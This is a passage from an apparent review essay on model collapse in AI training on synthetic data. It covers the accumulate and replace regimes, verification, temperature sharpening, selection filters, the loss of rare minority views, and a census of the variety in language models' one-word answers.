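The TinyStories experiment followed the same pattern. When each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the loss rose with every generation for all the model sizes and sampling methods that Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried. By the eighth generation, a model with 125 million parameters was writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the data accumulated instead, the loss stayed level or fell. When the team discarded the original stories but let the synthetic dataset grow, the models still got worse, though more slowly than with replacement, as the regression theory predicts. The loss of a model that generates molecular structures also stayed nearly constant over eight generations when data accumulated.

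The "real" data in the TinyStories experiment was simple model-written text, so it contained little rare content. A steady loss on such data doesn't show that a model would keep the rare content of human writing.

Kazdan and colleagues tested whether accumulation also prevents collapse in three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used to demonstrate it. The simplest was the repeated fitting of a bell curve. With $n$ samples per generation, the expected variance under accumulate settles at

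$$\sigma_0^2 \cdot \frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the original distribution. Under replace, the variance shrinks to zero. With 100 samples per generation, accumulate costs only about 1.6 percent of the variance. The tail suffers more than that figure suggests. If the centre of the curve stays in place, a 1.6 percent smaller variance means about 8 percent less probability beyond three of the original standard deviations.

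The second setting was kernel density estimation, which approximates a distribution by placing a small bump on every data point. Replacing the earlier data with synthetic data again made the fit worse with each generation. Accumulating synthetic data alongside the earlier data kept the fit stable, and sometimes made it better than with real data alone, because synthetic points filled gaps between the real ones. In the simplest version of the method, the loss may still diverge when data accumulates, but very slowly, and choosing the bump width carefully prevents this.

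In the third setting, the team fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of instructions and responses. Models trained only on their predecessor's responses deteriorated, while those also trained on all earlier data did not.

The team then tried the fixed budget in all three settings, as well as in linear regression and in pretraining on TinyStories. The loss rose faster than under accumulate and more slowly than under replace, and it usually levelled off at a higher plateau than under accumulate. Schaeffer and colleagues note that nobody has yet proved that it must level off. The fixed budget also exposes a gap in the argument that the internet never deletes its human text, because a human document stays in the pool forever but the tenth model has only a one-in-ten chance of training on it.

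Developers also filter web pages by quality, as Microsoft AI did, rather than drawing documents at random. Human text accumulates on the web, but each training set is a selection from the web, and that selection may favour some content in every generation. None of the three regimes includes such selection.

Kazdan and colleagues also tested how much the human data matters by fine-tuning the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on many mixtures of human and synthetic examples. With 1,024 human examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones lowered the loss. With more human examples, adding synthetic data almost always raised it. Both the number and the share of human examples affected the result, and some purely human datasets did better than mixtures with ten times as many human examples. So synthetic data can do harm even when the human data is kept, at least if the synthetic data isn't selected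 for quality.

### How far can one real data point go?

In May 2026, *Physical Review Letters* published a result that seems to make collapse very easy to avoid. *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (King's College London, 2026) announced that as little as one data point from the outside world could prevent collapse "in all cases". The article's preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), states only that one such point "may" prevent collapse, depending on the model and the data.

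The theory covers exponential families, a class of statistical models of the form

$$f(s \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)} \exp\Big(\sum_a \theta_a \phi_a(s)\Big)$$

Here $s$ is a possible outcome, each $\phi_a(s)$ is a feature of $s$ in the model, $\theta_a$ is the parameter for that feature, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Jangjoo and colleagues studied three examples: the Ising model, in which small magnets point up or down; a model with a separate parameter for every configuration of the magnets; and the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events. They acknowledge that large neural networks operate in a very different regime. King's College London reports similar evidence for restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network.

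The standard way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable, so the model's average for each feature equals the average in the data. New data from the model has the same average in expectation, but chance moves it slightly up or down. Nothing corrects these shifts, so over repeated rounds of training the average drifts until it reaches an extreme and stays there. If 70 percent of a set of independent magnets point up at the start, the model has a 70 percent chance of ending with all of them up and a 30 percent chance of ending with all of them down. Jangjoo and colleagues call this model collapse, and it fits the collapsing-variance definition.

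Now suppose that each generation's data also includes $m$ points from the real distribution $q$, alongside a much larger number from the model. In the long run, the probability of finding the model at parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

$$e^{-2m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \theta)}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's distribution is from the real one. The formula doesn't include the amount of synthetic data, because adding more weakens the influence of the real points but reduces random drift in the same proportion. This explains how a single real point can matter among a billion synthetic ones. But the theory requires a new real point in every generation, so one at the start would not be enough.

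Preventing collapse in this sense means only that the model never gets stuck at an extreme. Take a model with two outcomes, documents that express a certain opinion and documents that don't. If the opinion's real share is $r$, the formula implies that its share $p$ in the model follows a beta distribution, with density proportional to

$$p^{\,2mr-1}(1-p)^{\,2m(1-r)-1}$$

With $r$ at one half and one real document per generation, every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. With $r$ at one in 1,000, the opinion's share is below a tenth of its real value about 98 percent of the time. A million real documents per generation would keep the typical deviation to about 2 percent of the real share, even if synthetic documents vastly outnumbered them. The result therefore helps the sceptics' case, but for a different reason from the one in the headlines. A small share of human data can preserve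 a rare opinion if the absolute number of human documents is large enough.

Regularisation, a fitting method that penalises extreme parameter values, can also stabilise a loop without outside data. It prevented collapse in the Ising model, but in the Poisson example a comparable method worked only with outside data. Foffano's *Lost in Retraining*, a news article for the physics institute in Trieste where Marsili works, quotes him as saying that realistic applications often use such methods.

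### Source documents, checkers and human selection

Developers add far more than one outside data point to each generation. Rephrased text keeps the content of its source pages, people choose and edit the AI text they post, and developers check mathematics and programming solutions against answer keys or tests.

In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues measured what an outside check can add. They trained a model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a standard algebra problem whose exact answers are easy to compute. The model's single most likely answer was within 1 percent of the truth for 20.2 percent of the matrices. When the model produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate for 60.4 percent of the matrices. But when it chose among the 50 by its own probabilities, its choice was that accurate for only 19.2 percent, so identifying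 the good answers required an outside check.

A checker need not be perfect. Feng and colleagues analysed a task with two possible labels in which a generator gives the wrong label with probability $p$. The checker keeps a correct example with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. Correct examples are in the majority among those that survive if $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which is the same as

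$$p < \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

With unlimited data, a simple model trained on the examples the checker keeps becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below this threshold, and perfectly wrong if it is above. If the checker keeps 80 percent of correct examples and 20 percent of wrong ones, the threshold is 80 percent. Without a checker, it is 50 percent. The switch is this sudden only because the data is unlimited, but the threshold explains why even noisy tests can make synthetic data useful.

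The team also tested news summaries written by Meta's Llama 2. A model trained on unselected summaries was worse than the one that wrote them. Selection helped, but Llama 3, though a stronger model, selected these summaries less well than Llama 2 itself. A model can therefore sometimes improve its own training data, despite the failure with eigenvalues. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) develop this idea into a remedy for when human data is scarce. They prove that errors grow exponentially over the generations without either enough real data or self-verification.

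Checking synthetic data protects the properties that the check measures. An answer key for eigenvalues gives the correct answer for every matrix, however unusual. No comparable key exists for whether a patient on a ventilator is dead, and a checker that treats the most common view as correct would remove the minority view. Verification therefore explains the progress in mathematics and programming much better than it explains why rare values should survive.

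### How long would total collapse take?

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that even replace, the worst regime, would take an extremely long time to destroy all variety. In their simple model, a dataset has $D$ items, and each new generation consists of $D$ random draws from the previous one, with repeats allowed. Eventually every item is a copy of the same original. They give the expected number of generations until then as proportional to $D \cdot H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of its variety. For $N$ equally common outcomes, they write this as $D \log N$. There are around a quadrillion tokens of public text, so by their estimate humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

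The formula fails for large numbers of outcomes. Population geneticists use the same model to study how gene variants disappear by chance, and they find the answer by tracing copies backwards. Two items are copies of the same item in the previous generation with probability $1/D$, so their lines of descent take $D$ generations to meet on average. With $k$ lines there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs that could meet, and the next meeting takes about $D$ divided by that number. Adding up the waiting times from $D$ lines down to the last two gives

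$$\sum_{k=2}^{D} \frac{2D}{k(k-1)} = 2D\left(1 - \frac{1}{D}\right) \approx 2D$$

All items descend from a single original after about $2D$ generations on average, however varied the dataset was at the start. For a dataset that starts with $N$ equally common outcomes, the same method gives an expected time of $2D(N-1)\ln\frac{N}{N-1}$ generations until only one remains.

| Equally common outcomes | $D \log N$ | Time from tracing the copies |
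|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 $D$ | 1.4 $D$ |
| 10 | 2.3 $D$ | 1.9 $D$ |
| 1,000 | 6.9 $D$ | 2.0 $D$ |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 $D$ | 2.0 $D$ |

The conclusion about total collapse survives this correction easily. With a quadrillion items, $2D$ is two quadrillion generations.

But if the worry is about losing rare opinions, the relevant measure is how soon they disappear, not how long total collapse takes. That depends on how many documents express the opinion and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. In this model, an opinion found in a single document has an 84 percent chance of being gone after ten generations. The chance is about 60 percent for one in three documents and 0.6 percent for one in thirty. This fits Suresh and colleagues' finding that more frequent words survive longer.

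An opinion that appears in several hundred documents would typically last for hundreds of generations. Developers have trained only a handful so far, so random sampling alone can't have removed much except extremely rare content. Sharpening can work much faster because it makes rare content rarer in every generation rather than by chance, so the small number of generations so far doesn't rule out losses from sharpening.

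### The case that a little synthetic data does lasting harm

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) claim that even 1 percent of synthetic data can lead to collapse, and that adding human data doesn't fix it as long as the synthetic share stays the same. This seems incompatible with the sceptics' results.

Their main proof also concerns linear regression. Human examples follow the true rule and synthetic examples follow a slightly different one. Let $p$ be the synthetic share and $\delta^2$ the average squared difference between the labels that the two rules assign. A model that learns from both kinds of example ends up with a blend of the two rules, so its predictions are off by a fraction $p$ of the difference. With very large amounts of data, the usual sources of error vanish and this one remains:

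$$E_{\text{test}} \approx p^2 \delta^2$$

More data of the same mixture cannot reduce the error below this floor. Weighting the human examples more heavily doesn't help either, unless it removes nearly all influence of the synthetic ones. Dohmatob and colleagues also find that poor synthetic data generally harms larger models more, although the trend can reverse beyond a certain size. They report that experiments with image classifiers and with GPT-2 models trained on children's stories support the theory.

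The error floor is permanent, but it can be very low. With 1 percent synthetic data, the floor is one ten-thousandth of $\delta^2$. At that share, if $\delta^2$ equals the variance of the label noise, the floor exceeds the ordinary estimation error only with more than 10,000 examples per input dimension. With half the data synthetic, the floor is a quarter of $\delta^2$, which would be hard to overlook. The word "strong" refers to how hard the effect is to remove, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the damage is large.

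The two sides ask different questions and mean different things by collapse.

| Work | Question | What counts as collapse | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Does the error keep growing over the generations? | Error without an upper limit (in the theory) | Not under accumulate |
| Kazdan and colleagues | Do later models become useless? | Deterioration to the point of uselessness | Not under accumulate or a fixed budget |
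| Jangjoo and colleagues | Does the model get stuck on a few outcomes? | Loss of variance | Avoidable with outside data |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | Does more data keep reducing the error? | A changed scaling law | No, with a fixed synthetic share the error stops at a floor |

The dispute over definitions reflects a disagreement about how good synthetic data will become. In the regression model of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the gap between the synthetic and the true rule comes only from limited data, so it shrinks as each generation gets more examples. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the gap fixed while the amount of data grows. The error floor falls with every generation if better generators come ever closer to human text, but not if they keep a lasting difference, such as a preference for typical phrasing.

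The evidence from language models is mixed. In the fine-tuning experiment of Kazdan and colleagues, synthetic examples did harm when human ones were plentiful, which fits the pessimistic theory. The pretraining experiments of Kang and colleagues don't fit it, because their fitted curves project a lower floor for every mixture with synthetic text than for Common Crawl alone. But raw web pages are a poor match for the test texts. In the theory, "synthetic" covers any data whose distribution differs from the test data, so messy human pages can do the same kind of harm.

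Other theoretical results also depend on their assumptions. *When Models Don't Collapse*, a 2025 conference paper, proves that models fitted by maximum likelihood can avoid collapse when data accumulates across generations, even as the share of human data approaches zero, but that collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly without some of the standard assumptions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the theory in *A Tale of Tails* as implying that enough real data overcomes the predicted change in the scaling law.

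### What the sceptics forecast

Schaeffer and colleagues base their forecast on published results, giving more weight to those from realistic conditions. They don't expect a catastrophic rise in population risk, because datasets keep growing and improving, and synthetic text is added to human text rather than replacing it. They think scaling laws may change, but that synthetic data could also relieve a shortage of human text. Their forecast covers only pretraining. In post-training, developers use much smaller datasets, and a model may learn a task entirely from another model's answers, which is closer to replacing human text.

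They do expect models to lose some of the real tail, and perhaps whole clusters of real data, at an unknown rate. Some of this loss would happen without synthetic data, and they consider it unclear how much synthetic data adds. They say that, as far as they know, no one has connected the choice between replacing and accumulating data to any measure of collapse other than population risk. This slightly understates what is known, because Kazdan and colleagues showed that accumulating data preserves the variance of a bell curve, but no such result exists for the tail of human text.

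## Can rare values disappear while average performance holds?

Performance on common and rare data can move in different directions, so good average results don't show that the tail is intact. *Teacher's pet* (2021) gives an early example from image classifiers. Distilling one network into another of the same design raised average accuracy by 0.4 percent compared with ordinary training, but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 percent. In *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, Wang, Narasimhan and Zhou (2022) describe a similar drop in performance on rare subgroups and classes. They reduced it by training for the worst class as well as for the average, so distillation need not have this effect.

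A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so these results can't show what happens to opinions in a language model. But they show that a single round of training on a model's output can raise average performance while lowering it where it was already weakest.

A language model could lose rare content in three ways. Random sampling can miss it, sharpening can make it rarer in every round, and a filter can reject it for being unlike the material the filter treats as good. More data fixes the first problem but not the other two.

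### Sampling: content missed by chance

If a share $p$ of documents expresses a view, the chance that a random sample of $n$ documents contains none of them is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For a view found in one document per thousand, the result depends heavily on the size of the dataset.

| Documents in the dataset | Expected number with the view | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 790 | 0.8 | 45 percent |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37 percent |
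| 3,000 | 3 | 5 percent |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005 percent |
| 1 billion | 1 million | Practically zero |

The first two sizes come from an experiment in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained medical language models on several collections of records, including 790 clinical notes and 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients. A condition that doctors mention in one note per thousand could easily be missing from collections of this size before any model generates text.

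At web scale, chance removes only extremely rare content, since even a view found in one document per million appears about 1,000 times among a billion documents. People with little text are the most exposed. In the position paper *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out that communities with little data, money or computing power may turn to synthetic text because real data is expensive to collect. The synthetic text then easily outweighs their small human datasets.

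A large corpus can still contain very little on a particular question. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, studied this with a simple language model that counts which tokens follow each context, a context being the text that comes just before. They measured variety by the probability that two tokens drawn after the same context differ. If each generation learns only from its predecessor's output and sees the context $n$ times, the expected variety $V$ after $m$ generations is

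$$V_m = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^m V_0$$

Ten generations remove about 1 percent of the variety in a context with 1,000 examples, but about 65 percent in a context with ten. Seddik and colleagues note that when there are many possible contexts, each may have few examples even in a large corpus.

Rare opinions can disappear in the same way. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents has only 200 on a narrow question of medical ethics, and one in a hundred of those takes the minority side. A fresh sample of 200 documents on the question would miss the minority side about 13 percent of the time.

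Real models should do better than the formula suggests. It treats contexts as unrelated, whereas a neural network can learn about a rare question from similar ones. It also assumes the replace regime. Sampling is therefore mainly a danger for small, specialised datasets that are regenerated repeatedly.

### Sharpening: a loss that averages barely register

Temperature is a setting that controls how closely the software follows the model's probabilities when it generates text. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens; at 0.5, for example, the software squares each probability before rescaling.

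Suppose, for illustration, that human-written documents are split 90 to 10 between yes and no on whether a patient on a ventilator is dead if their brain has irreversibly stopped functioning. Squaring the two shares gives 0.81 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum of 0.82 turns the split into 98.8 to 1.2. If the next model learns these new proportions exactly and the software squares them again, the split becomes 99.98 to 0.02.

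The loss on this question rises, because the model now gives too little probability to an answer that a tenth of the human documents contain. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat, and the first round costs

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.988} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.012} \approx 0.13 \text{ nats}$$

If losing rare values worsens a model's predictions on only one token in 10,000, its average loss rises by one ten-thousandth of the average increase on those tokens.

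| Rounds of squaring | Share of the rare answer | Added loss on the question (nats) | Added average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 percent | 0.13 | 0.000013 |
| 2 | 0.02 percent | 0.55 | 0.000055 |
| 3 | About 1 in 43 million | 1.43 | 0.00014 |

After three rounds the rare answer has almost vanished, but a model's perplexity would have risen only from 20 to 20.003. Researchers would have trouble noticing this change. The curves that Kang and colleagues fitted to their training runs predicted the loss with an average error of 0.41 percent, or about 0.012 nats on a loss of 3 nats. That error is more than 80 times the increase in loss after three rounds. A benchmark that accepts only the most common answer would show no decline. If it sampled one answer per question, the score on such questions would rise from 90 to 98.8 percent after the first round.

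Weaker sharpening than squaring has the same effect over more rounds. At a temperature of 0.9, one round reduces the rare answer from 10 percent to 8 percent, and ten rounds reduce it to about 0.2 percent. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) names two other settings that remove rare content from generated text. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps only the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With top-p set to 0.9, an answer with a probability of 90 percent reaches the threshold alone, so the other answer disappears in one round.

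These figures are illustrative and were not measured on any model. They depend on four assumptions: the question has two possible answers, each model learns the proportions exactly, the sharpening is the same every time, and each training set contains only the previous model's output. The last assumption is the least realistic, since developers keep their human data.

### What human data preserves

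Human data can be added to the same example. Let a share $a$ of each generation's training data be human text in which the rare answer keeps its original frequency $p$, and let the rest be sharpened output from the previous model. If $q_t$ is the rare answer's share in generation $t$'s training data, then

$$q_{t+1} = a\,p + (1-a)\,\frac{q_t^2}{q_t^2 + (1-q_t)^2}$$

For a rare answer, the second term soon becomes tiny because it squares a small share. Nearly all the remaining examples then come from the human text, and the share settles near $a$ times the original frequency. The results below use $p$ = 10 percent.

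| Human share of the training data | Rare answer's share in the training data, long run | Its share in text generated at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 9.1 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 50 percent | 5.1 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 10 percent | 1.0 percent | 0.01 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.0001 percent |

The rare answer's share shrinks but never reaches zero, however many generations follow. This supports the sceptics against the claim that sharpening must eventually erase minority views. But with 10 percent human data, the share falls close to its final value after only two generations, so even a short history of training on synthetic text could have done most of the damage. Here too, the damage would be hard to detect from the average loss, which rises by only about 0.000014 nats.

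The last column shows what users would see if the software answered them at the same low temperature. With 10 percent human data, the model still gives the rare answer a probability of 1 percent, but it would appear in only one reply in 10,000, so users would almost never see the view it expresses.

The rule of thumb works only for views that are already rare. If 40 percent of people hold a view and half the data is human, the view settles at 25 percent rather than the 20 percent the rule gives, because sharpened text still expresses it fairly often. The calculation also treats all synthetic text as sharpened opinion. A rephrased page that keeps the opinions of its source would count as human text for this purpose, so the effective human share of many pretraining mixes is higher than the share labeled human.

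### Sharpening when data accumulates

In *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) proved how sampling temperature affects a model in the accumulate regime. Their process starts with a fixed set of human examples. A model trains on the set and generates a new example at a chosen temperature, which is added to the set before the model trains again. They assume that the model closely reproduces the proportions in its training data.

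At a temperature of exactly 1, the proportions drift by a limited amount if the training errors average out, and they drift less when the original set is larger. At any temperature below 1, the distribution collapses towards a few outputs, even though nobody deletes any. With perfect learning, it almost always collapses towards a single output. A temperature above 1 doesn't fix this, because it pushes the surviving outputs towards equal shares, which erases the information about which views are common. Marchi and colleagues say that only enough outside data in each round prevents the collapse.

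Accumulation makes the collapse much slower, however. In the example with a 90/10 split and squaring, the same process reduces the rare answer to about 1.1 percent of the pool when the pool reaches ten times its original size, and to 0.11 percent at a hundred times. Nearly all the remaining examples of the rare answer are in the original human documents, and the synthetic text only dilutes them. A developer can therefore undo most of the loss by sampling the human documents more heavily, as long as someone can still identify them.

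Schaeffer and colleagues cite this work among the results suggesting that population risk will probably not diverge when data accumulates. That is a fair reading for a temperature of 1. But Marchi and colleagues consider it especially unlikely that everyone who generates text for the public web leaves the temperature at 1, and their theorems predict degeneration at every other setting.

### Selection: a filter with an incomplete reference

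Filtering is a standard defence against bad synthetic data, and the eigenvalue experiment of Feng and colleagues showed that it can work well when the check is reliable. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when the filter compares new data with a reference set that covers only some of the real cases. They were thinking of institutions such as hospitals and banks, which can't pool their records for privacy reasons. A hospital that treats mostly elderly patients might reject an accurate synthetic record of a child because it resembles none of the hospital's own records.

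Their proof adds a filter to the repeated fitting of a bell curve in the accumulate regime. Only the fraction of new samples closest to a fixed target joins the pool. Kazdan and colleagues had shown that the variance settles close to its original value without the filter. Adding it moves the mean to the target and drives the variance to zero.

The samples that pass are always more tightly grouped than the pool they came from, so each batch narrows the pool a little. Nothing widens it again, and the original human data becomes an ever smaller part of the total. Qiao and colleagues also prove that after $t$ generations the total variance is at most of the order of $t^{-\psi}$, where $\psi$ is a positive constant. Under such a power law, much of the variety disappears early and the rest fades slowly. If $\psi$ were one half, the variance would fall to a tenth after 100 generations and to a hundredth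 after 10,000.

The theorem assumes that the target never changes and that no new human data arrives after the start. It also covers only bell curves, so the team simulated four other kinds of distribution, with samples of 100, 300 and 500 per generation. The table shows the spread remaining after 200 generations, as a multiple of the original.

| Starting distribution | Accumulate | Accumulate with selection |
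|---|---|---|
| Bell curve wider in some directions than in others | 0.96–0.99 | 0.07–0.08 |
| Several clusters of equal size | 0.95–1.02 | 0.05–0.09 |
| Several clusters of unequal size | 0.97–1.03 | 0.07–0.14 |
| Distribution with heavy tails | 0.98–1.04 | 0.01–0.02 |

Larger samples made little difference to the effect of selection, although they do reduce the loss of rare content by chance. In the replace regime, selection reduced the spread to zero in every case.

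The results for the unequal clusters are the most relevant to minority views. Under accumulate, the smallest cluster made up between 21 and 28 percent of the distribution, depending on the sample size, and selection lowered this to 16 or 17 percent. The cluster therefore lost between a fifth and two fifths of its share, while the overall spread fell by more than 85 percent. So selection can make the data much more uniform before it removes a group. But for the spread to fall that far, the clusters must also have narrowed or moved together, so a cluster's remaining share doesn't prove that its distinctive content survived.

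The image experiments were closer to real training. Qiao and colleagues first trained an image generator on 50,000 real pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten kinds of object. In each later round, they generated four times as many images as they needed, used a filter to select a quarter of them, and added those to a pool from which they drew the next training set. In one test, the filter's reference pictures were all aeroplanes, and it favoured images close to their average. The other nine kinds quickly became less common. None had been rare, since each made up a tenth of CIFAR-10. Unlike sharpening, a biased filter can remove common content too, because it selects images by their distance from the reference pictures, not by how common they are.

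In a second test, ten parties each used a different, skewed portion of the real images as a reference. After ten rounds, the filter that kept images near the centre of its reference gave a Fréchet inception distance of 116, compared with 106 for random choice (lower is better). When the parties built a joint reference without exchanging their raw images, the distance fell to 71. Ordinary filters also helped when the references were representative from the start, so the harm came from gaps in the references rather than from filtering itself.

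On photographs of faces, however, the ordinary filters beat random choice even with skewed references, probably because faces are so alike that any portion of the data represents the rest fairly well. The image experiments are also harsher than the word "accumulate" suggests, because Qiao and colleagues used the real pictures to train the first generator and as references but left them out of the pool.

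In their one experiment with a language model, Qiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, to summarise English news articles. They filtered its summaries by their word overlap with reference summaries from technology news only. Models trained on the filtered summaries did worse on other topics than models trained on randomly chosen summaries, and the gap appeared early and remained. The researchers say that they don't intend this as a comprehensive test of language models. A topic is also a much coarser category than a moral view.

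Large developers have far broader references than a single hospital, but their filters may still exclude rare values, because a quality filter is trained on examples of writing that someone has judged to be good. Jarvis and colleagues warn, without having measured the effect, that automated filters may remove authentic but uncommon language, such as slurs that a community has reclaimed, and let standard synthetic prose through.

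Even a moderate effect can matter. Suppose a filter keeps 80 percent of the documents that express a common view and 40 percent of those that express a rare one. The ratio of rare to common documents halves in every generation, so a view that starts at 10 percent falls to about 0.35 percent after five generations of purely synthetic data. Adding human text would again keep the view's share above some minimum. But if the same filter also screens the human text, the view makes up less of what is added, and that minimum is lower.

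### The limits of the accumulation theorems

The sceptics' best theoretical result is the upper limit on error that Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved for linear regression, but it applies only to the error averaged over all inputs. It also assumes that each generation's synthetic labels contain as much random noise as the human ones. Kazdan and colleagues' result on variance likewise assumes that nobody sharpens or filters the samples. When Marchi and Qiao changed these conditions, variety was lost even though the data still accumulated.

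A limit on the average does imply a limit on the tail, but a very loose one. Suppose a theorem guarantees that synthetic data adds no more than $\varepsilon$ to the average loss, and the tail makes up a share $\pi$ of the data. Measured against the true proportions, the added loss on any question is never negative, so the tail cannot account for more than the whole of $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{added tail loss} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\pi}$$

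If a theorem guarantees that average loss rises by at most 0.01 nats, and the tail is one token in 10,000, loss in the tail could still rise by as much as 100 nats. In the squaring example, a rise of 1.43 nats was enough to reduce an answer's probability from one in ten to one in 43 million. A theorem would have to limit the rise in average loss to less than 0.000013 nats to rule out even the first round of squaring on such questions, and the published bounds are much looser than that.

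None of this shows that the tail has been lost. A developer who generates text at a temperature of 1, keeps the human data and filters lightly would satisfy most of the theorems' assumptions. For developers who do otherwise, the theorems don't establish whether the tail survives.

### Wouldn't specialised tests show the loss?

A sceptic can accept all this and still reply that a loss large enough to matter would show up in some test. A test made up only of rare cases would reveal damage that an average over all text dilutes. In the squaring example, such a test would show an easily measurable increase of 0.13 nats on every question after one round. Asking the model the ventilator question 100 times would also reveal the change, because the minority answer would appear about ten times before the sharpening and about once after it. Xie and Hu report that performance on rare entities and other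 long-tail material deteriorates early, and they consider the signs of collapse straightforward to monitor.

The medical experiments partly support this. He et al. fine-tuned GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on real records, then trained each later generation only on records the previous one had written. By the fourth generation, the radiology reports in their sample no longer mentioned masses, nodules or fractures, while common findings such as pneumonia remained. The models grew more confident on text like their own, so a hospital that tested them only on similar synthetic records would have seen them appear to improve.

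On real notes, however, perplexity rose from 17 to 787 over the four generations, and the vocabulary of the radiology reports shrank from about 12,000 words to 200. This was a severe collapse in the replace regime, so it isn't an example of rare content disappearing while average performance on human text holds. It does show what can go wrong when developers test on the wrong data.

The same study also gives a reason to doubt that the usual warning signs, such as the fall in distinct phrases that Xie and Hu recommend watching for, are enough. In the glaucoma notes, the number of different words more than tripled and the variety of phrases also rose, because the models were adding irrelevant material. Meanwhile, the terms doctors use to distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5 percent less frequent. The researchers found this drop only because they counted those terms.

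The sceptic's reply is therefore strongest where people already have a list of the rare things that matter. Radiologists know that a report should mention a fracture, and they have real reports for comparison. Such lists seldom exist for minority moral views, and on a test that accepts one correct answer per question, a model's score would rise as those views disappeared. If developers tested a wide range of minority views and found them intact, that would be good evidence against a serious loss. High scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge are not good evidence, because a model could get them without the rare views.

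## Are current models narrower than people, and is synthetic data the cause?

One way to look for lost variety is to ask a question with many correct answers and count how often each one is given. For *The One-Word Census* (2026), Tapan Parikh of Cornell Tech asked 105 language models to name a tree, and 95 percent of the answers were "oak". In a survey of American students, 31 percent gave that answer first. Parikh found similar gaps in most of the categories for which human data exist. Current models seem narrower than people, at least in their default answers, but it is much less clear that synthetic data is the cause.

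### The One-Word Census

Parikh used 96 prompts, such as "Name a virtue" and "Name a painter", each with an instruction to reply in one word. One prompt, "Pick a word", gave no category. Nearly every model answered every prompt eight times, in separate conversations and at a requested temperature of 1. The models came from more than twenty developers and ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1. A computer can compare one-word answers by exact match, so no second model has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing.

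In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of replies. "Sahara" made up 99 percent of the answers for deserts, "hammer" 95 percent for tools, and "rose" 92 percent for flowers. In the median category, the top answer made up 58 percent of replies. Virtues were the most varied, with "honesty" at 23 percent. When any English word was allowed, the models answered "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

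Models that avoided the top answer mostly gave the same alternative. For example, mustard made up 91 percent of the condiments other than ketchup. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, their replies included twelve different fruits, but 78 percent were durian or rambutan.

To compare individual models, Parikh scored each answer by how unexpected it was given the other models' answers. If the other models gave answer $a$ a total of $n(a)$ times among $N$ replies, and $V$ is the number of different answers in the category, the answer's surprisal in bits is

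$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n(a)+1}{N+V}$$

Adding one to the count keeps the score finite for an answer no other model gave. If the other models named ten different trees in 832 replies, and 790 of those replies were "oak", another "oak" would score about 0.1 bits and a tree none of them named would score 9.7. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. Each extra bit means its answers are, on average, half as likely among the other models' replies.

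| Model | Average surprisal (bits) | Replies that differ from the panel's top answer | Replies no other model gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.30 | 73 percent | 32 percent |
| Hermes 4 70B | 3.68 | 61 percent | 16 percent |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.23 | 55 percent | 8 percent |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.06 | 40 percent | 2 percent |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 1.61 | 36 percent | 0 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.41 | 35 percent | 0 percent |
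| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 21 percent | 0 percent |

The most conformist models are the main assistants of large developers. Models with light post-training, or with a persona added by enthusiasts, are the most divergent. The top answer takes a larger average share among the 87 models from major laboratories (64 percent) than among the other 18 (56 percent), so small and unusual models don't cause the concentration.

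The score doesn't measure quality. In a sample of 22 answers that only Phi-4 gave, 15 were valid and most of the others were in the wrong category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. A model can also score high just by sampling more widely. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, so that the software would always return the most probable answer, Phi-4's score fell to 3.32 but was still the highest in the panel.

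### Compared with people

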